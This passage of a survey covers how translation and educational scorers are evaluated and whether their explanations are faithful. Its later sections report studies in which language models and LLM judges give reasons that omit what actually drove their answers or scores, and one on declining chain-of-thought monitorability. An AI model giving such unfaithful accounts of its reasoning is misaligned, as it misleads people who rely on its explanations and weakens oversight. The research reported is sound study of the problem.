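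A few unusual language pairs also raise that average. Many of the Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, so annotators marked the entire text as one error, and many Maasai translations had errors marked from beginning to end. When two annotators mark a whole paragraph as wrong, they agree on hundreds of characters. The median for the second annotator is only 34%, and for Japanese and Chinese the two annotators agreed with each other barely more than the best metric agreed with a person.

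Even so, the metrics did badly. On Ukrainian, where the second annotator reached 37%, no metric got above 9%. Anyone who used one of these lists to recalculate a score or tell a translator what to fix would mostly have been working from the wrong words.

### How the matching rule changes the ranking

Some of the poor results come from how WMT counted. Perrella and colleagues compared several rules for deciding whether a metric has found an error, and the choice of rule greatly affected the results.

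Suppose a person marks two errors in the sentence "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", "Austria" (7 characters) and "in withdrawal" (13, counting the space). Metric A marks all 34 characters from "Austria" to the end, while Metric B marks only "Austria".

| Rule | F1 for metric A | F1 for metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: both ends of the span must agree | 0 | 0.67 |
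| Any overlap: one shared character is enough | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Character count, similar to WMT's rule in 2025 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Partial credit for each error | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Under the character count, A has a recall of 1 because it marks all 20 wrong characters, and a precision of 0.59 because 20 of the 34 characters it marks are wrong. B marks only 7 of the 20 wrong characters. Perrella and colleagues object that this method gives long errors more weight than short ones, although severity in MQM and ESA does not depend on length.

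They recommend the last rule in the table, *match with partial overlap and partial credit* (MPP). It pairs each marked span with at most one human span, calculates precision and recall for each pair, and averages over spans, so every error has the same weight. A's single span can be paired with only one of the two errors. The best choice is "in withdrawal", which gives a precision of 13/34. Recall is 1 for that error and 0 for "Austria", so the average is 0.5.

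Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so Perrella and colleagues tested the rules with metrics they had deliberately made worse. First they stretched every marked span by a few characters on each side. Under the any-overlap rule, the stretched versions scored higher than the originals, so a developer could raise a metric's score just by marking more text. Exact match was too strict, since a few extra characters cut every metric's score almost to zero.

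Then they deleted some of the marked errors at random, which should lower a metric's score. It did when they pooled all the spans in the test set before calculating F1, which is known as *micro-averaging*. When they calculated F1 for each translation and averaged the results, known as *macro-averaging*, the deletions raised the scores. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in their test sets had no marked errors, and a metric that marks no errors gets a perfect score on all of those.

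The difference shows in the 2025 results, for which WMT published both averages. AIP came second among the three main entries under micro-averaging but first under macro-averaging, with 30% against 16% for AutoLQA and 14% for GemSpanEval. Perrella and colleagues rescored the two language pairs with MQM annotations and added four language models of their own to the comparison. A second version of AutoLQA, which found less than 6% of the errors, came last of 13 under MPP with micro-averaging and first under exact match with macro-averaging.

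The rule can even reverse the description of a metric. On those two language pairs, AIP's main entry had a precision of about 7% and a recall of 34% under WMT's character count, which suggests that it marks far too much. Under MPP, its precision was 35% and its recall 10%, which suggests that it marks too little. A metric that marks a few very long spans would fit both descriptions.

With MPP and micro-averaging, the open language model Qwen3 235B had the best result on these data, 22%, using a detailed prompt but no special training. GemSpanEval's two versions reached 21% and 20%, and the larger xCOMET reached 18%. Perrella and colleagues also used older test sets in which three people had annotated each translation, so they could treat one person's marks as the standard and score the other two people's marks in the same way as the metrics.

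| Test set | Two human annotators | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | 31.1 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 29.9 |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 |

The gap is much smaller here than in WMT's own results, and it almost disappears for the two pairs with Chinese. The language pairs, annotation scheme and models also differ, so the matching rule accounts for only part of the change.

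Earlier research on the same annotations found that automatic metrics consistently matched or beat people at predicting scores, but people still do better at finding errors. Perrella and colleagues suggest this is partly because a metric can miss one major error, report another that doesn't exist, and still get the MQM score exactly right. High agreement on scores is therefore no evidence that the errors a metric lists are real.

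### Language models as annotators

Two studies from October 2026 reach different conclusions about whether language models can do the annotator's job. Almaghout and colleagues at Apple gave four models versions of the instructions that human annotators receive, without examples. The table compares the agreement between two people with the agreement between models and people, measured as F1 from 0 to 1.

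| What had to match | Two people | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap, MQM data from 2023 | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major errors, same data | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors, same data | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Punctuation errors, same data | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Any overlap, ESA data from 2025 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Shared characters, ESA data from 2025 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |

Punctuation errors hardly affect an MQM score, but minor errors do. Good translation systems now make few major errors, so minor ones increasingly decide which of two systems ranks higher. People also struggle to identify minor errors consistently, and two annotators would produce noticeably different lists.

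The models failed most clearly on Egyptian Arabic. The researchers estimated that about 60% of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Human annotators gave such translations a score of zero, and the prompt required the models to do the same, but the models gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. A list of wrong words is not much help when the problem is the language of the whole text.

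Popov and colleagues, at the Russian technology company Yandex, got much better results with newer models and more effort on the prompt. They had three professional linguists annotate each of 600 translations from English into Russian. Scoring one linguist against the other two gave an F1 of 45.5%. On the same translations, GPT-5.4 reached 31.3% with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, and the larger xCOMET reached 24.3%.

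Their own single-prompt metric, ORBIT-SC, reached 48.7% with the same model. Its prompt has brief instructions and two worked examples, chosen to cover most kinds and severities of error. Several experts had agreed on the annotations in those examples, and this mattered more than the number of examples. In an earlier test with GPT-5.2, F1 was 39.3% without examples and 37.0% with noisy examples based on WMT's own annotations.

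In ORBIT-MC, the strongest version, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro annotate the translation separately, and Claude then merges the three reports. It reached 52.1%, clearly above the third linguist. Popov and colleagues then compared it with a second annotator on five other language pairs from WMT, without changing the prompt or the Russian examples. ORBIT-MC did better than the annotator on three pairs and worse on English–Italian and English–Chinese.

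These figures use the any-overlap rule, which Perrella and colleagues showed favours long spans. Popov and colleagues chose it to test whether a metric finds the right place, not whether it matches the exact boundaries. The rule is reasonable for an editor who will read the whole sentence anyway, but it makes the comparison with the linguists less reliable.

ORBIT-MC found errors as well as an expert, but its scores were not as good as an expert's. When Popov and colleagues computed MQM scores from the marked errors, the third linguist's scores picked the better of two translations 75.3% of the time and ORBIT-MC's did so 69.3% of the time. One likely reason is severity. They found that judging severity is a separate skill from finding errors, and that both people and models tended to underrate major errors. Calling a major error minor changes an MQM score by 4 points, almost as much as missing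 the error.

The study also raises doubts about the standard that WMT used in 2025. Popov and colleagues scored WMT's ESA annotations against the linguists' and found a precision of 62% but a recall of 12%. WMT's annotators were mostly right about what they marked, but they left most of the errors the linguists found unmarked. A metric that found one of these unmarked errors would have lost points for a false alarm. Perrella and colleagues saw a similar pattern across the 2025 entries, whose average precision was 22% against MQM annotations and 10% against ESA.

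The 2025 results probably understate the metrics' accuracy, at least on language pairs where annotators marked few errors. But the linguists' list of errors isn't definitive, since the third linguist matched less than half of what the other two had marked. A student or translator who challenges a computed score will often find an expert who agrees with them.

### WMT's change of approach in 2026

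For 2026, WMT made error detection the first of its three main evaluation tasks. The instructions from WMT26 (2026) ask entrants to mark each error's position in the translation and call it minor or major, with a separate entry for anything that the machine left out. WMT then converts the errors into a score and enters it in the contest for predicting scores, unless the entrant opts out:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; 100 - 10M - 2.5m)$$

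M and m are again the numbers of major and minor errors. A translation with two major errors and three minor ones scores 100 − 20 − 7.5 = 72.5. A translation scores 0 if a single major error covers the entire text, as when it is in the wrong language. WMT also converts each error list into a verdict for the third task, which is to identify translations with no errors.

This rule gives each type of error a fixed penalty, but the human scale has no fixed penalties, because WMT's annotators still set a slider after marking errors. The two scores can differ widely on short texts. With "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one, "I don't speak Spanish!" gets 87.5 under the rule, while the organisers' 2025 illustration gave it 25. The difference should be smaller on the long passages that WMT now uses, where one wrong word affects the whole less. A developer who finds the penalties unsuitable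 can enter a separate scorer in the second task.

WMT also replaced its character count with a version of MPP and micro-averaging that accounts for severity. A minor error has a quarter of the weight of a major one, so a metric receives a smaller penalty for reporting a nonexistent minor error than a nonexistent major one. The 2025 rule penalized both mistakes equally if the spans had the same length.

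The human annotations for 2026 mark 561,481 errors in the output of 48 translation systems, 49% of them major (*In the Blind*, 2026). The errors have no category labels, so the data can show whether a metric finds the right words and rates their severity correctly, but not whether it identifies the type of error.

The organisers presented their findings in October 2026. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which suggests that smaller models with public weights did well in at least some of the tasks. For the score contest, WMT planned to label scores converted from error lists separately from direct predictions. This would let readers compare the two kinds of score on the same translations and against the same human ratings.

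## The case for judging scorers by their results

Testing programmes judge human graders mostly by the grades they give. They train people on a rubric, have two of them grade some of the same answers, and check how often the two agree. Nobody can inspect what went on in a grader's head. Supporters of the results-based view would treat automatic scorers the same way. In their view, a testing company may use a scorer whose grades pass enough tests, even if no one can trace those grades to their inputs.

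The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* points out that nobody fully understands how people score either, and asks whether a machine's different method is "necessarily wrong". In its example, students use a table of facts about energy sources to argue for one of them. A grader who enjoys a student's joke or shares their beliefs may overlook a missing fact, while an automatic scorer may rightly treat the joke as off-topic. But most automatic scorers learn from human grades, so the Center also wants evidence that those grades are valid. A scorer trained on grades that reward jokes could learn to reward them too.

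### How testing companies check a scorer

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson et al., 2012) describes the evidence that should support automated scoring in a high-stakes test. The scorer should suit the purpose of the test and agree with human graders. Its scores should also relate sensibly to independent measures. For example, students who write good science answers should tend to do well on multiple-choice science questions. Developers should check that the results hold across questions and versions of the test, and look at the consequences for all test takers and for particular groups.

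The framework's numerical limits for agreement are still widely used, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023). The table applies them to an invented scorer. In this example, two human graders have a QWK of 0.80 with each other. Human grades average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.80, and the scorer's grades average 1.10.

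| Check | Usual limit | Invented scorer |
|---|---|---|
| QWK or correlation with human grades | At least 0.70 | 0.74 |
| How far QWK falls below that of two humans | Less than 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 |
| Standardised mean difference (gap between the averages, divided by the standard deviation) | Less than 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 |

The scorer passes all three checks, but it would fail the second on an easier question where two humans reached 0.90. The 0.70 limit is used because a scorer with that correlation accounts for about half of the variation in grades (0.70 squared is 0.49). That is a low standard for a test that decides a student's future. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* evaluated scoring of the state's school tests using QWK, the standardised mean difference and exact agreement.

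Casabianca and colleagues, who work at the testing organisation ETS, explore another measure, the *proportional reduction in mean-squared error* (PRMSE). It compares the scorer with an answer's "true score", meaning the average grade that a very large number of raters would give it:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

M is the automatic score, T is the true score, E is the average over all answers and Var(T) is the variance of the true scores. A perfect scorer gets 1, and one that gives every answer the average true score gets 0. If three answers have true scores of 0, 1 and 2 and the scorer gives them 0.5, 1 and 1.5, PRMSE is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

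Inconsistent raters lower QWK but don't limit PRMSE. On one writing question, two people's grades correlated at only 0.82, yet the scorer's PRMSE was 0.986, so it predicted the raters' shared view almost perfectly. The measures can also conflict. Casabianca and colleagues found a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01 on one question, which would normally be good enough for use. The PRMSE was only 0.25, a warning that a testing company would have missed if it had checked only the usual limits.

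Averages over all students can also hide a problem with one group. Suppose English learners make up a tenth of the students, and a scorer gives them 0.18 points too little on average and everyone else 0.02 points too much. The errors cancel out, so the overall mean difference is zero. Developers have to calculate the mean difference for each group separately to find the problem.

A scorer that passes a test once may fail later even if its software hasn't changed. The most accurate scorers are trained on one question and one sample of students, and the Center for Assessment warns that their scores become less accurate when the mix of good and bad answers changes. Unusual answers need separate tests because they are too rare to affect overall agreement much. A tester can submit a blank page, a copy of the question, or a correct answer in an unexpected form. Many current systems also send unusual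 answers to a person.

### What the tests leave out

In educational testing, *validity* means how well theory and evidence support how people use a score. Agreement is only part of that evidence. A scorer may miss some of the ability the test is meant to measure, or respond to something irrelevant, such as length.

*Validity Arguments for AI‐Based Automated Scores* (2022) therefore argues that scorers should be transparent and use features relevant to the ability being tested, as far as is currently feasible. It concedes that many scorers can't reach high accuracy without some features that are hard to explain or not obviously relevant. The tradition behind the agreement limits thus requires more than good results, but much less than Kim and colleagues, who require every step to be open to inspection.

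It is useful in practice to ask which features a scorer uses, because one that rewards length may agree well with human raters until students find out and start padding their answers, and by then the scorer is already in use.

### The NAEP challenges

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what US students know and can do. It reports results for the country, states and groups of students, but not for individuals. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs it, has held two contests for automatic scorers.

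The first, in 2021, covered reading. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), entrants had to submit predicted scores, an account of how their models could be interpreted, an analysis of bias between groups, and the system's running cost. NAEP's scoring team read the technical reports before anyone looked at accuracy. Fifteen of the 25 registered teams finished, and three of those failed this review. On some questions, the predictions for English learners showed significant bias, which the group analysis is meant to detect.

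The second contest, in 2023, covered ten maths questions for fourth and eighth grade. *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment* (Morris, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the two entries that won a grand prize. Entrants received 251,370 graded answers for training and had to predict the grades of another 27,930. On each question, a scorer's QWK with human grades had to be within 0.05 of the QWK between two humans, half the gap that the older framework allows. The standardised mean difference between any two demographic groups could be no more than 0.10.

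Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a separate set of DeBERTa networks for each question. The table shows their results on six of the ten.

| Question | Scorer and human | Two humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number operations, grade 8 | 0.963 | 0.956 | +0.007 |
| Properties of numbers, grade 4 | 0.986 | 0.984 | +0.002 |
| Probability, grade 4 | 0.945 | 0.946 | −0.001 |
| Geometry, grade 8 | 0.950 | 0.980 | −0.030 |
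| Mathematical reasoning, grade 8 (one of two) | 0.889 | 0.933 | −0.044 |
| Mathematical reasoning, grade 4 | 0.841 | 0.928 | −0.087 |

The scorer missed the limit only on the last question. Across the ten questions, these figures average 0.934 for the scorer and 0.957 for two humans (the paper prints slightly higher averages, which don't match its own rows). The Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023) reports no substantive differences between groups. All but one of the teams used language models, mostly small ones by today's standards. The other team did not meet the accuracy limit on any question.

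On the results-based view, this was a success. But agreement with human scores doesn't guarantee that identical answers get identical scores, as the geometry question shows. It had three parts, and the contest asked only for the score on part A. Morris and colleagues also gave the network the student's answers to parts B and C. Those answers didn't directly affect the human score for part A, but students who got them right were more likely to get part A right too, so the extra information probably helped the network predict grades. It also means that two students could write exactly the same answer to part A and receive different scores, which a student would reasonably call unfair.

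Agreement with human grades is an even weaker guide to a scorer's accuracy when those grades are inconsistent. On one question, human graders marked the response "1:2" right about as often as they marked it wrong. Whichever mark a scorer gives that response, it will match the human grades only about half the time, so its agreement rate doesn't show whether its mark is correct.

### What the missing explanations mean

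The maths contest offered a separate award for interpretability, which required teams to explain their models in terms of the mathematical ability they were measuring and to look for bias in more depth. Kim and colleagues' statement that no entry met the criteria refers to this part of the contest. The winners had passed the earlier transparency check, so it evidently required much less.

In an article that Sobieski (2023) copied to a mailing list, Mark Schneider and John Whitmer of the Institute of Education Sciences wrote that none of the contest's winning teams had satisfactorily explained its predictions, and that AI tools for education will not advance without more transparency. They also asked whether people could describe their own decisions as clearly as language models were expected to in the contest.

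The award is evidence that the organisers wanted explanations, but not that they wanted them more than accuracy, since a team could win a grand prize without providing an explanation, as the winners did. The award also doesn't show whether students want explanations, because no student receives a NAEP score to dispute. The demand came from officials who have to defend the results in public.

The outcome is also weak evidence that traceable scoring is too difficult. Most teams started with a black-box network and had to explain it afterwards. A fairer test would require traceability from the start and then compare accuracy. Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore that way, but they tested it on written answers in science and English, not maths.

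### Experiments on people who receive explanations

If users trust a well-tested scorer without explanations, a testing company has less reason to provide them. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested this with students in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*. After asking students what they needed from an explanation, the researchers designed a full-text description of how the system works in general and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially how far it was from the grade students had expected.

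This result counts against both general descriptions of a scorer and the results-based view. Proponents of that view can mainly offer students a statement of the scorer's accuracy, which made no difference to students' trust. The experiment didn't test an explanation of why a particular essay got its grade, which a traceable score would provide.

*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) reports that telling people about the SHAP mechanism behind a language model's essay scores significantly increased their subjective trust. Explanations should help people trust correct scores more and wrong scores less. An explanation that raises trust in both would make errors harder to catch. Jacovi and Goldberg saw the same danger in explanations that are convincing but false.

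The closest evidence on catching errors comes from Sarti and colleagues' translation experiment, described earlier, in which machine-marked highlights did not consistently save time but may have helped professionals fix somewhat more of the planted errors. The same design would work for grades. Researchers could change some grades at random, show explanations to half of a group of teachers, and count how many wrong grades each half corrected and how many right grades each half spoiled, which trust ratings can't measure.

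### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including exam scorers and software that uses those outcomes to steer a student's learning. Several of its requirements concern how well a system performs. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 13 requires developers to tell the schools or exam boards that use a system how accurate it is.

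Article 13 goes further, requiring a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override a score and who know the risk of relying on it too much. Schools must also tell students when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

Article 86 comes closest to a right to a traceable grade. It applies to decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. A failed school-leaving exam could plausibly qualify, but a mark for homework probably wouldn't.

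The Article doesn't clearly require an account of the scorer's computation. Suppose a scorer gives the answer about pandas 1 point and a teacher confirms the score. The school could explain that the scorer proposed the grade, the teacher agreed, and the answer never said how pythons differ. This explanation might satisfy the Article even if the scorer had mainly counted words. The guidance on US credit law discussed earlier is stricter, because it calls for the factors that a lender actually scored.

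These rules for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. EU data protection law already limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

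### When one grade is wrong

Tests of a scorer's output can show that 4% of its grades are wrong, but not which ones. The winning NAEP entry shows how this can affect a student. On eight questions, including the probability question, a simple program first checked the words and word pairs in each answer. If they resembled those of bad answers, the program gave the lowest score without passing the answer to the DeBERTa networks.

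On the probability question, this filter rejected about 1.5% of the training answers that people had graded above the minimum. Such answers would get the lowest score from a program that hardly considers how their words fit together. The scorer as a whole still agreed with human graders almost exactly as well as the graders agreed with each other. That agreement figure is correct, but it doesn't help students whose answers are rejected this way.

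Defenders of the results-based view can reply that such a student needs a correct grade more than an explanation. A person can regrade the answer without knowing anything about the scorer. For high-stakes tests, Morris and colleagues suggest that the scorer replace one of two human graders, and that another person grade the answer when the scorer and the remaining grader disagree. This would catch many of the filter's mistakes before anyone complains, but somebody still has to read every answer, which gives up much of the saving.

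If the scorer works alone, students have to ask for corrections. Conijn and colleagues' results suggest that students react to how a grade compares with the one they expected, so a confident student may appeal against a fair grade and one who expected to fail may accept an unfair one. A successful appeal also fixes only one grade. If the score came with a note that the filter had rejected the answer, the examiner could find every other answer it had rejected and have people grade those too.

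## Whether an explanation shows how the score was computed

The four views differ first on how far to trust the reasons given with a score. Researchers can settle part of this question by changing the text, the prompt or the explanation and seeing what happens to the score.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to delete the words an explanation highlights and see how much the score changes. Suppose a scorer gives the panda answer 1.8 out of 2, and the explanation highlights "bamboo" and "eucalyptus". Deleting both words lowers the score to 1.1, while deleting two random words lowers it only to 1.7. The explanation passes because the highlighted words affected the score more than the random ones did. It would fail if both deletions gave 1.7. The random deletion is needed for comparison because almost any damage to a sentence can change its score.

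Researchers can also test an explanation by adding a cue to the answer. When they add the line "This answer was written by an expert" to a copy of the answer and change nothing else, the score rises from 1 to 2, so the line caused the rise. An explanation that attributes the higher score to the clear comparison of diets leaves out the cause. This test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but it can't prove that one is faithful, because the scorer may respond to cues that the researchers didn't test.

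If an LLM judge writes its reasons before its score, researchers can edit the reasons and see whether the score changes. Suppose the judge writes "The answer never explains how pythons differ" and gives 1 point. A researcher changes "never explains" to "explains" and lets the judge continue from there. If it still gives 1 point, that sentence probably had little effect on the score. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) edits every intermediate step of a model's reasoning in this way and reports the share of steps that pass. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) instead cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for the answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model had probably settled on it by then.

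The strictest test is to recompute the score from the explanation alone, without seeing the text. If a metric lists "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one, WMT's 2026 rule gives 100 − 10 − 2.5 = 87.5, so the metric passes if it reported 87.5. xCOMET would fail, because in the earlier example its marked errors gave 0.76 but its final score was 0.43.

Written reasons rarely come with a formula, so researchers use a weaker test. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an LLM reads a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, first without the explanation and then with it. A good explanation should improve the predictions, but the improvement also depends on which LLM is predicting. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a strong LLM got 63% of one set of predictions right before it saw any explanation, and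 a weaker one got 41%, so the strong one had less room to improve.

None of these tests relies on anyone's judgment of whether the explanation seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against relying on people's judgment, and LLMs do no better. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three LLM judges each rate 2,800 explanations of refused requests. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but rated a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one only 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named would reverse the refusal. On this more concrete question, one judge ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one about 96% of the time.

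### Stated reasoning that leaves out the cause

In the best-known planted-cue experiment, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) pushed models towards wrong answers, for example by making A the correct option in every worked example in the prompt. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 36% on a set of tasks, and the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

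The same review describes a model that received a hint that the answer to a problem was 4. An analysis of its internal computation found that it worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. An LLM judge could similarly settle on a score of 25 and then look for enough errors to justify it. Models also sometimes make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer, so they must have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

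Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used prompts with nothing planted in them, which addresses a possible objection that the earlier prompts were artificial. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite yes/no questions and collected ten answers to each question from 15 leading models of the time. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

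Gemini 2.5 Flash was given each question in this pair 200 times. It correctly answered "no" to the first question 198 times, and a sample explanation was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered "no" to the second question 126 times, where the explanation was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" and generated an argument to fit.

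Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched its general leaning on questions of that kind. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended reasoning. Accuracy did not fully explain these differences, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had a rate of 1.84%, about four times that of the older but similarly accurate Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

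Another possible explanation is that a change in wording makes a model recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because they could detect some of the leaning inside the models before the reasoning began. The low rates don't prove faithfulness, because a model that answers both questions consistently may still have reached its answers in a way it didn't write down.

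Most of these models are now well out of date, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to follow. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining improves (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

### The rationales of LLM judges

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the planted-cue test to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, picked the better text in each pair and briefly explained why. The researchers added false labels, such as that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the labels.

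GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled 1950. It never mentioned the dates in its rationales. Its settings removed randomness, so the labels must have changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. The rationales for those pairs therefore left out something that affected the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used six judges and six kinds of label. The table shows the results for dates with five of the judges. "Shift" is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped. "Mentioned" is the share of rationales that referred to the dates.

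| Judge | Shift, answers | Mentioned, answers | Shift, stories | Mentioned, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The verdicts of the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories, but the dates never appeared in its rationales. The dates often appeared in Gemma's and Qwen's rationales for factual answers but almost never in those for stories, though they affected the verdicts about as much on both tasks. A developer who finds that a judge's rationales include what influenced its verdicts on one task therefore cannot assume that they will on another.

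Some rationales also included information that had little or no effect on the judge's choices. The author's supposed ethnicity appeared in 25% of Gemma's rationales on factual answers and 46% of Qwen's, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their choices by 0 and 3 points, respectively. Someone who searched the rationales for signs of bias would have suspected ethnic bias in these two judges and missed the effect of dates in most of the others.

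A writer who lost would not learn from the judges' reason that the same text would have won with a different date. The praise for the winner could still be true, since the date may only have broken ties between two good texts, and the judges may have had room for only a short reason.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested five small open models as judges of summaries of equal quality. The models judged pairs of summaries that were paraphrases of each other, one labeled as written by an LLM and the other by older software, then judged them again with the labels swapped. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When asked to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, they still changed 76% to 82%.

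Prompting the judges to work through the criteria even made them easier to mislead with padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 9% to 14% of verdicts shifted towards that summary under this prompt, compared with 4% to 11% under the ordinary prompt. More detailed reasons therefore don't guarantee that the score depends on them.

A stricter procedure made the verdicts much more stable. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, could not change them afterwards, and was told to score from the notes alone. Changing the labels changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts, and padding changed at most 2%. But the scoring prompt still contained both summaries, so the judge could have used them despite the instruction. The paper treats stable verdicts as necessary for faithful explanations, but not as proof of them. Editing one of the notes and scoring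 again would test more directly whether the score depends on the notes.

A judge's verdict can also depend too little on the text being judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took replies from medical conversations, each with one criterion to meet, and reversed each reply so that the verdict should flip. The verdict flipped in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. If a judge gives both replies in a pair the same verdict and explains each verdict by what the reply says about the criterion, at least one of the explanations must be wrong.

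The reasoning a judge writes before scoring may influence the score even if its later explanation is false. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests the two separately. The researchers insert a reason for leaving something out of the answer into a model's hidden reasoning, then ask the model why it is missing. They sort the replies into honest disclosures, fabrications and evasions. As the title indicates, the inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models' explanations tended not to disclose this. A testing company that shows students only an explanation written after the grade should therefore test that explanation, even if the reasoning written before the grade has passed its own test.

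### Attributions

Attribution software measures how the score responds to changes in the input, so it does not rely on a model's account of itself. Bueno and colleagues, whose scorers rated teachers' feedback from 1 to 7, used the removal test. They deleted the ten sentences that SHAP had picked for each fine-tuned network and the ten that each LLM judge had picked for itself. The table shows roughly how far the score fell in total, compared with deleting random sentences of similar length.

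| Scorer | Who chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | The judge itself | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The judge itself | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The judge itself | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the LLMs' choices. The table supports this only weakly, because deleting the sentences Qwen chose changed Qwen's score more than deleting SHAP's choices changed any network's score. Their stronger evidence is that deleting the sentences an LLM chose barely affected the fine-tuned networks' scores. But Qwen's list was meant to explain Qwen's score, and it could do that perfectly without explaining BERT's. The results do show that the quality of explanations varies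 greatly between scorers, whichever method produces them.

Attribution methods also often disagree about the same score. Suppose the invented scorer, which gives 25 to any translation with a wrong word, gives 90 to one without. For "I don't speak Spanish!", occlusion gives both wrong words zero, as before, because fixing only one would not raise the score. SHAP divides the 65-point loss equally between them, giving each −32.5. Both calculations are correct, but only SHAP's shows how much of the loss to assign to each word.

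*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many reported disagreements are to be expected because the methods measure different things. It cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. Disagreement shows that a method is unstable only if the settings are the same, as when integrated gradients ranks the words differently on two identical runs. This argument is sound, but it doesn't help a student who receives one of two conflicting explanations without knowing what its method measures.

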